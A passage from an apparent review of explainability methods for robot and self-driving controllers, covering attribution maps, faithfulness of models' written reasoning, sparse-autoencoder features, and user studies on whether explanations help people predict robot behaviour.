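In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed at least once during the run. In tasks that test spatial relations, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the body state later. The instruction mattered early in the LIBERO-Goal tasks, which all take place in the same scene, so the image cannot show which task to do. This agrees with a simpler test by Grant and colleagues, in which the same model, given no instruction, succeeded in 96% of runs on LIBERO-Object but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal.

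Kim and Park then replaced the top one to five blocks from each ranking and measured how much success fell. They also tried keeping only those blocks. Higher scores are better in both columns of the table.

| Ranking method | Success lost by replacing top blocks | Success from keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time and rerunning | 0.780 | 0.017 |
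| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Rankings based on the next action do much better than chance but miss some of the blocks that determine whether the task succeeds. Replacing one block at a time and running the robot to the end recovers most of the difference in the first column, using a fraction of the resources. The low scores in the last column show that five blocks are rarely enough for the robot to succeed.

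#### When later inputs make up for earlier ones

An early input may seem unimportant because a later one can replace it. Kim and Park found 1,046 pairs of blocks in which the two inputs together contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. In these pairs, the later input raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the early input was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing.

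This 3.3-fold increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs were bound to show some increase. Two inputs contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions exactly when the later one helps more without the early one. Better evidence comes from 38 of the strongest pairs, which Kim and Park retested in new combinations. The effect persisted, averaging 6.6 points, but was less consistent from pair to pair.

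In 62.5% of the cases of this type examined in detail, the later input made up for the early loss even though the gripper stayed off its original path. Distance from a successful run is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the task succeeded.

All these results come from one model in simulation, with one reference run per task. IMPACT-VLA also cannot show which object in an image mattered, something GRAF-VLA is designed to do. Nobody has yet combined the two methods, although masking single objects in a chosen phase would be a natural next step.

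### Attribution for robots that follow directions

A robot that follows directions through a building may need evidence from earlier images. Suppose it has to pass a pool table and then stop at a television. When it decides to stop, the television may be visible only in earlier images, and older images show the pool table, which no longer matters.

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining Navigation Decisions* that the maps from an earlier attribution method hardly changed as the robot moved from one part of the instruction to the next. Maps from different stages were 96.8% similar. Their method also multiplies attention by gradients, but it estimates which part of the instruction each image belongs to and gives more weight to past images from the current part. This reduced the similarity to 57.4%.

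Random maps would also differ between stages, so the masking test is more informative. Yao and colleagues masked the highlighted regions, measured how much less likely the chosen action became, and subtracted the average effect of random masks. Their method scored 0.320 on one benchmark, compared with 0.177 for the best older method, but only 0.285 against 0.278 on another. They also used the maps to diagnose mistakes. In one case, the robot went straight on instead of turning right at the living room, and the attribution was still on the word "kitchen" from the previous clause. They did not check this diagnosis by changing the instruction. In a demonstration on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, they compared maps only by eye.

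### The robot's own written reasoning

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they act. The text can resemble an answer from a rule template, but the controller itself produces it and then uses it as an input when choosing actions. The text may still be a poor explanation. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions.

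One way to test whether the reasoning matters is to cut it short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) made a model choose its action after only some of its reasoning steps and measured how far this action was from the usual one. The difference was notably small with no reasoning at all, which suggests that the model could largely choose its action without it. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model began as a version of OpenVLA that never needed to reason in words.

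Replacing the reasoning text gives more direct evidence. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a model called DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, and its success rate on the original LIBERO-Goal tasks was 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instructions but inserted the reasoning that the model writes for the correct ones, the rate rose to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks, so the actions do depend on the reasoning text. With the correct instructions, the rate was 97.3%, which is 38 points higher, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction probably also affects the actions directly, though the conflict between the instruction and the inserted reasoning may account for part of the gap.

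Training appears to affect how useful the reasoning is. In *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), when the effects of a model's actions changed, its success rate fell by 32.0 points if it had only learned to imitate written reasoning and by 31.6 points if it did not use reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps only after further training that rewards success at the task.

#### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

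In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's written reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They studied self-driving cars. First, a person compared a driving model's reasoning in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The planned path often became more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

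They then defined five checks for a piece of reasoning. The description must match the scene, the justification must follow from the description, and the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification. The planned path must also match both the manoeuvre and the justification. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each check. In a sample of 100 cases, its judgements matched those of the majority of four people 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check.

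Foutter and colleagues used Gemini's judgements to train a smaller model, Pinocchio. They then used Pinocchio to reward a driving model for consistent reasoning. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data. Path error is the average distance from the path a human driver took.

| Training | All five checks passed (%) | Description matches scene (%) | Path matches justification (%) | Path error |
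|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 6.12 |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 4.17 |
| Plus reward for matching the expert's reasoning | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 4.28 |
| Plus reward from Pinocchio | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 4.32 |

The model with the most accurate paths gave justifications that did not match its paths in about 40% of cases. Rewarding consistency improved it considerably and increased path error by only about 4%. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels for Pinocchio and judged the final results, which favours the model trained with Pinocchio.

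In the most direct test of faithfulness, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and changed its path for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading driving model. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. In one example, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

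Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could pass all five checks and still choose its path through a separate computation, with the text only rationalising the choice. Their tests also covered only planned paths, which no car drove.

### What has replaced rule extraction?

The closest successor to rule templates is a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find conditions inside the network. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. In a language model, they can guess this meaning from the texts that activate the feature, but this is harder for a robot, whose outputs are movements.

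*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore links features to events. Its method finds moments when the path of the robot's hand changes and groups similar ones within each task. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model labels the groups with stages such as approach, contact and release. The method then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at these events. A high-ranking feature might switch on when the gripper closes, much like the predicate "gripper closed" in a rule.

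Unlike most extracted rules, these links have been tested causally. Jin and colleagues weakened or strengthened the chosen features while the robot acted. In OpenVLA, suppressing single features selected by events reduced success more than suppressing features selected in other ways. In π0.5, changing single features in the vision-language part had almost no effect, while changing features in the decoder made it fail whichever scoring method had selected them. Because the events depend on the hand's path, the method also misses an object that slips without changing that path.

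The autoencoder can fail to reproduce a layer accurately enough for the robot to work. At one layer of OpenVLA, it reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the originals with its output, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA writes each action as seven symbols with 256 possible values each, and small errors are enough to select the wrong ones. The same replacement left π0.5's success rate at 95% or higher. Features may also be redundant. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model.

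#### Replacing whole activations

Grant and colleagues also recorded entire sets of π0.5's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations in a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements followed the recorded task. On a real UR10e arm, this happened in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs.

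They conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why it often fails when someone moves an object slightly. But they inserted the activations into the last two of the decoder's 18 layers, for every action in the chunk. Little computation remains after those layers, so the robot would probably repeat the recorded movement even if earlier layers had used the object's position to plan it. Without inserted activations, the real arm did go to the moved object. The experiment shows that late activations contain a specific movement, but it is weaker evidence of how the model chooses that movement.

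Other researchers build readable structure into the controller instead of extracting it later. In *NS-VLA* (2026), the model turns the instruction into a symbolic plan and carries out one basic action at a time. An observer can see which step the robot is on, but the motor commands within each step still come from a neural network that needs explaining.

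## Do these explanations help people predict what the robot will do?

Some explanations help people predict what the robot will do, but people are poor judges of which ones. In several experiments, participants preferred one kind of explanation but made better predictions with another. In one experiment, participants felt that they understood a robot better but did no better on a test of their understanding.

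### Liking, trust, reliance and prediction

To measure liking, researchers ask people to rate an explanation or to choose between two. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire about the robot. Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking a robot's advice or letting a car keep driving. It does not depend only on trust, because people may also rely on a system to save time or effort, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. To measure prediction, researchers show people a situation and ask what the robot will do next.

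These measures can disagree, as the sentence extracted from the toy log about when the robot turns left shows. People may well like the sentence because it is clear and sounds sensible, but it is wrong for some states outside the log, and anyone who believes it will predict the wrong action there. A questionnaire would probably not reveal this error, but a prediction test that included one of those states would.

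People can also predict correctly without learning anything from the explanation, because they expect robots to behave sensibly. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people watch demonstrations and then predict a robot's path in new grid worlds. The study showed mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons so that participants could not guess which ones the robot would avoid. Participants seemed to remember the robot's policy better if they had corrected deliberately wrong demonstrations and explained their reasoning.

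Many evaluations do not test whether explanations help people predict what the robot will do. The evaluation of the Explainable Control Framework used an imaginary "simulated user". Of the 18 people who used the behaviour graphs of Bauer and colleagues, 16 preferred them and found them less work, but made no better decisions.

### Trees, text and programs

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four ways of presenting the same driving policy. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each saw the policy as a decision tree, a paragraph generated from a template, a simplified and better laid out version of that paragraph, or a program made of if-else statements.

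Participants began with a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up". For each answer, they rated their confidence. Afterwards they answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them, and finally filled in a questionnaire about usability and trust. The main score measures the improvement:

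score = Σ cδ with the explanation − Σ cδ without it

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the confidence rating from 0.2 to 1, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who changes a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 points.

People with the tree predicted best. After adjusting for their earlier answers, they got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the original paragraph. On the main score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than the other three formats. No format had a significant effect on trust.

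The text formats did relatively better among people with little computer science experience, while more experience favoured trees and programs. The opening video showed the car crashing in half of the experiment's conditions and showed the same policy reaching the finish line in the other half. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system, but they predicted its behaviour as well as people who saw the successful run.

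The experiment isolates the effect of format because every explanation was exactly right. The car's policy was a three-level decision tree, chosen from a collection of policies that people had specified. A tree distilled from a neural controller would usually be larger and sometimes wrong, so its advantage over text might shrink. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement between the two rounds may come from seeing the clips again, although this would not explain the differences between formats.

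### Clips and saliency maps for game agents

Researchers can show selected clips of a policy in action instead of describing it. An earlier study, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), tested whether saliency maps make such clips more informative. The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

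The 133 participants were divided into four groups. Two groups saw clips drawn at random from each agent's games. The other two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks states where the expected future reward differs greatly between actions and skips states similar to ones it has already picked. VIPER gives extra weight to much the same states when it trains a tree. In one group of each pair, the clips also had saliency maps, computed with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

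Participants described each agent's strategy and named up to three objects most important to that strategy. They also saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. The researchers used these choices to measure whether people's trust matched the agents' scores.

Participants who saw selected clips identified the important objects better and were more satisfied than those who saw random clips. When neither group had saliency maps, those who saw selected clips were also better at picking the stronger agent.

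Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results. The maps seemed to help people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen, and to help them pick the stronger agent when the clips were random. With about 33 people in each group, either trend could be chance.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and some found them irrelevant. Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that moving highlights are hard to follow in a video. They also point out that maps are harder to interpret for an agent than for an image classifier. Someone who sees a highlighted ghost still has to work out whether the agent intends to chase it or avoid it. No task required participants to predict the agent's next action, so the study measures their general understanding of the agents more than their ability to predict single actions.

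### Outlining the objects around a robot

De Heuvel and colleagues applied a similar idea to their lidar-guided wheeled robot. People wearing a virtual-reality headset watched the robot drive between obstacles. The display outlined each object in white, with thicker outlines for objects that had more influence on the controller.

To set the thickness, the program calculates the gradient of the robot's forward speed with respect to each lidar distance. It takes the absolute values, rescales them so the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, and gives each object the highest score among the lidar beams that hit it.

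This leaves out several things that someone predicting the robot's path would need:

- The outlines do not explain turning. The two-wheeled version of the toy robot always drives at the same average forward speed, so this method would find no influence from an obstacle that makes it swerve.
- Without the sign, a thick outline does not show whether the robot would slow down or speed up as the object came closer.
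- The largest gradient always becomes 1, so an object can get a thick outline when nothing in the scene has much effect on speed.
- The goal gets no score, although the display marks its position on the floor.

Twenty-four people each watched 48 scenes with five obstacles. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the participant then ranked the obstacles by importance to the controller. The scenes covered every combination of outlines and visible lidar rays, so a quarter of them had neither.

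The researchers compared each ranking with the gradients' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and, on average, 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects form ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people put about 7.6 pairs in the right order with outlines and 7.1 without. The difference is statistically significant but small. Many participants could apparently guess the order from how close an object was or whether it lay in the robot's path.

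The "correct" ranking came from the same gradients that set the outlines. The task therefore tested whether people could read the display, and it would have given the same result even if the gradients explained the robot's movement poorly. Asking people where the robot would go after it stopped would have tested prediction directly.

The effect on how people felt, measured by questionnaire, was larger. Their average rating of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour was 4.6 out of 7 with no display and 5.5 with the outlines. But the average was also 5.5 with only the lidar rays, which show what the robot senses but not how the controller uses it. The rays had no significant effect on the rankings. Neither display significantly changed the answers to the question about trust.

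### Concepts inside a self-driving car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is meant to give people explanations they can use while a vehicle is moving. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested it on a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, 2026), and MIT News summarises the work in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

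The method starts with a trained planner, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the surroundings and then into a path for the car. CW-Net changes it as follows:

1. Insert a classifier in the middle of the planner. It converts the internal summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
2. Make the last part of the planner use these concepts to choose the path.
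3. Train the classifier on scenes in which the concepts are already labelled. The researchers used 130 million examples.
4. Train the system to make the same driving decisions as existing planners.
5. Show the concepts to the driver or engineer as the car moves.

The unit h₁ in the toy network already works much like one of these concepts. We could label it "obstacle near", and setting it to zero would remove the swerve.

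#### Is this a post hoc explanation?

CW-Net is post hoc in that engineers can add it to an existing planner, but its explanations are not separate from the controller. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, stresses that the concepts directly determine how the car drives and are not guesses made afterwards. Adding CW-Net therefore creates a new, partly readable planner, and the explanations apply to that planner. To explain the original, an analyst would have to treat the new planner as a surrogate. Tomov, who works at Motional, reports that the new planner's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%, but as with other surrogates, similar performance does not prove that two planners act for the same reasons.

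This design makes the explanations more faithful than a separate commentary would be, because changing a concept's value can change the path. It does not guarantee that the label describes the value accurately. For example, a value labelled "close to cyclist" might also rise near a parked motorcycle. Someone reading the label would then misunderstand the car, even though the value did influence its path.

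#### Tests with drivers

The researchers used an experimental planner with known weaknesses and an experienced safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed the concept for a stopped vehicle, although there was none. Knowing that the planner was reacting to a nonexistent vehicle made its behaviour easier to predict.

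In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net showed that it was not. A separate emergency system was stopping the car, and the driver became more cautious as a result. MIT News writes that the model was not properly set up to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not use this information. In both accounts, the planner would not have stopped the car by itself.

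The cyclist test shows how an explanation can correct a prediction about failure. Watching more stops would not have revealed the problem, because the planner and the emergency system produced the same visible behaviour. A driver who trusted the planner might have been unprepared if the emergency system reacted too late.

These tests involved a safety driver who could question the display and compare it with the road. The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using scenes recorded in Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. The announcement does not include the size of the improvement, so it is hard to compare with the benefit of decision trees in the highway study.

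### Do wrong explanations make people rely on a robot too much?

A fluent explanation could make people accept a robot's mistakes. Researchers usually measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The evidence is mixed, and little of it comes from studies of explanations of learned robot controllers.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types of explanation with no explanation. The 286 participants answered questions about short stories with advice from a virtual assistant, pictured as a small humanoid robot. Five of its fourteen suggestions in the main task were wrong, and any explanation given with them supported the wrong answer. People accepted wrong advice about equally often in all eight groups. Those who rated the explanations as easier to understand and use reported more trust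 (a correlation of 0.56) but were no more likely to follow the advice. With only about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The paper also cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a decision-making tool, even when it was wrong.

The same group later ran experiments with a simulated car, reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose where the car should turn in a city with roadblocks. An assistant suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree or a map of important image regions. About 30% of its suggestions were wrong, and these came with clues that participants had learned to recognise, such as a reference to the weather.

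Thirty people tried explanations in the form of maps, sentences and trees. They liked sentences best, and accepted wrong advice significantly more often with maps than with sentences. Trees took the longest to read, but people who made a mistake with a tree were less likely to make another one right afterwards. In a second experiment with 60 people, participants accepted more wrong advice when a program chose formats based only on their preferences than when it also considered which formats had helped them avoid mistakes.

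The format of an explanation can therefore affect over-reliance, and people do not reliably prefer the safest format. But every participant received explanations, so the experiments do not show whether people would have accepted wrong advice less often without them. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, so the errors were easier to control than those of a real extraction method.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) found that errors in a self-driving car's explanations reduced people's comfort, willingness to rely on the car, and even confidence in its driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average preference for relying on the car was 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with a few errors and 1.60 with many. These are stated preferences, and participants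 did not have to decide whether to take over a moving car.

Errors that people do not notice are more worrying. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, an explanation that hid the model's use of race and gender made people much more willing to deploy the model. For simulated robots, the best evidence is Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue study, in which the 29 participants failed to spot false statements in the explanations. They predicted a robot's next move, read an explanation and then predicted again. Some explanations came from a language model given a tree path, and others from the same model given only logged samples, from which it had often inferred the wrong strategy.

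The explanations based on paths multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, and by about 14 compared with explanations based on logged samples. If people were right half the time without an explanation, they would be right about 80% of the time with paths and 22% with samples. This suggests that the explanations based on samples made predictions worse than no explanation did, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that comparison. False content is probably not the only reason, because a plain template listing the conditions on the path led to about equally poor predictions.

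Despite this large difference, participants did not significantly prefer either kind of language-model explanation. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the robot's current strategy but said they liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different robot. Participants did prefer explanations written by a human expert, even though these did not lead to significantly better predictions than the path-based ones.

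The participants only predicted the robot's next move, so the study does not show whether they would have let it make a dangerous mistake. Researchers could test this by giving one group a fluent but wrong explanation of a learned controller and another group no explanation, then comparing how often each group steps in before the robot fails.
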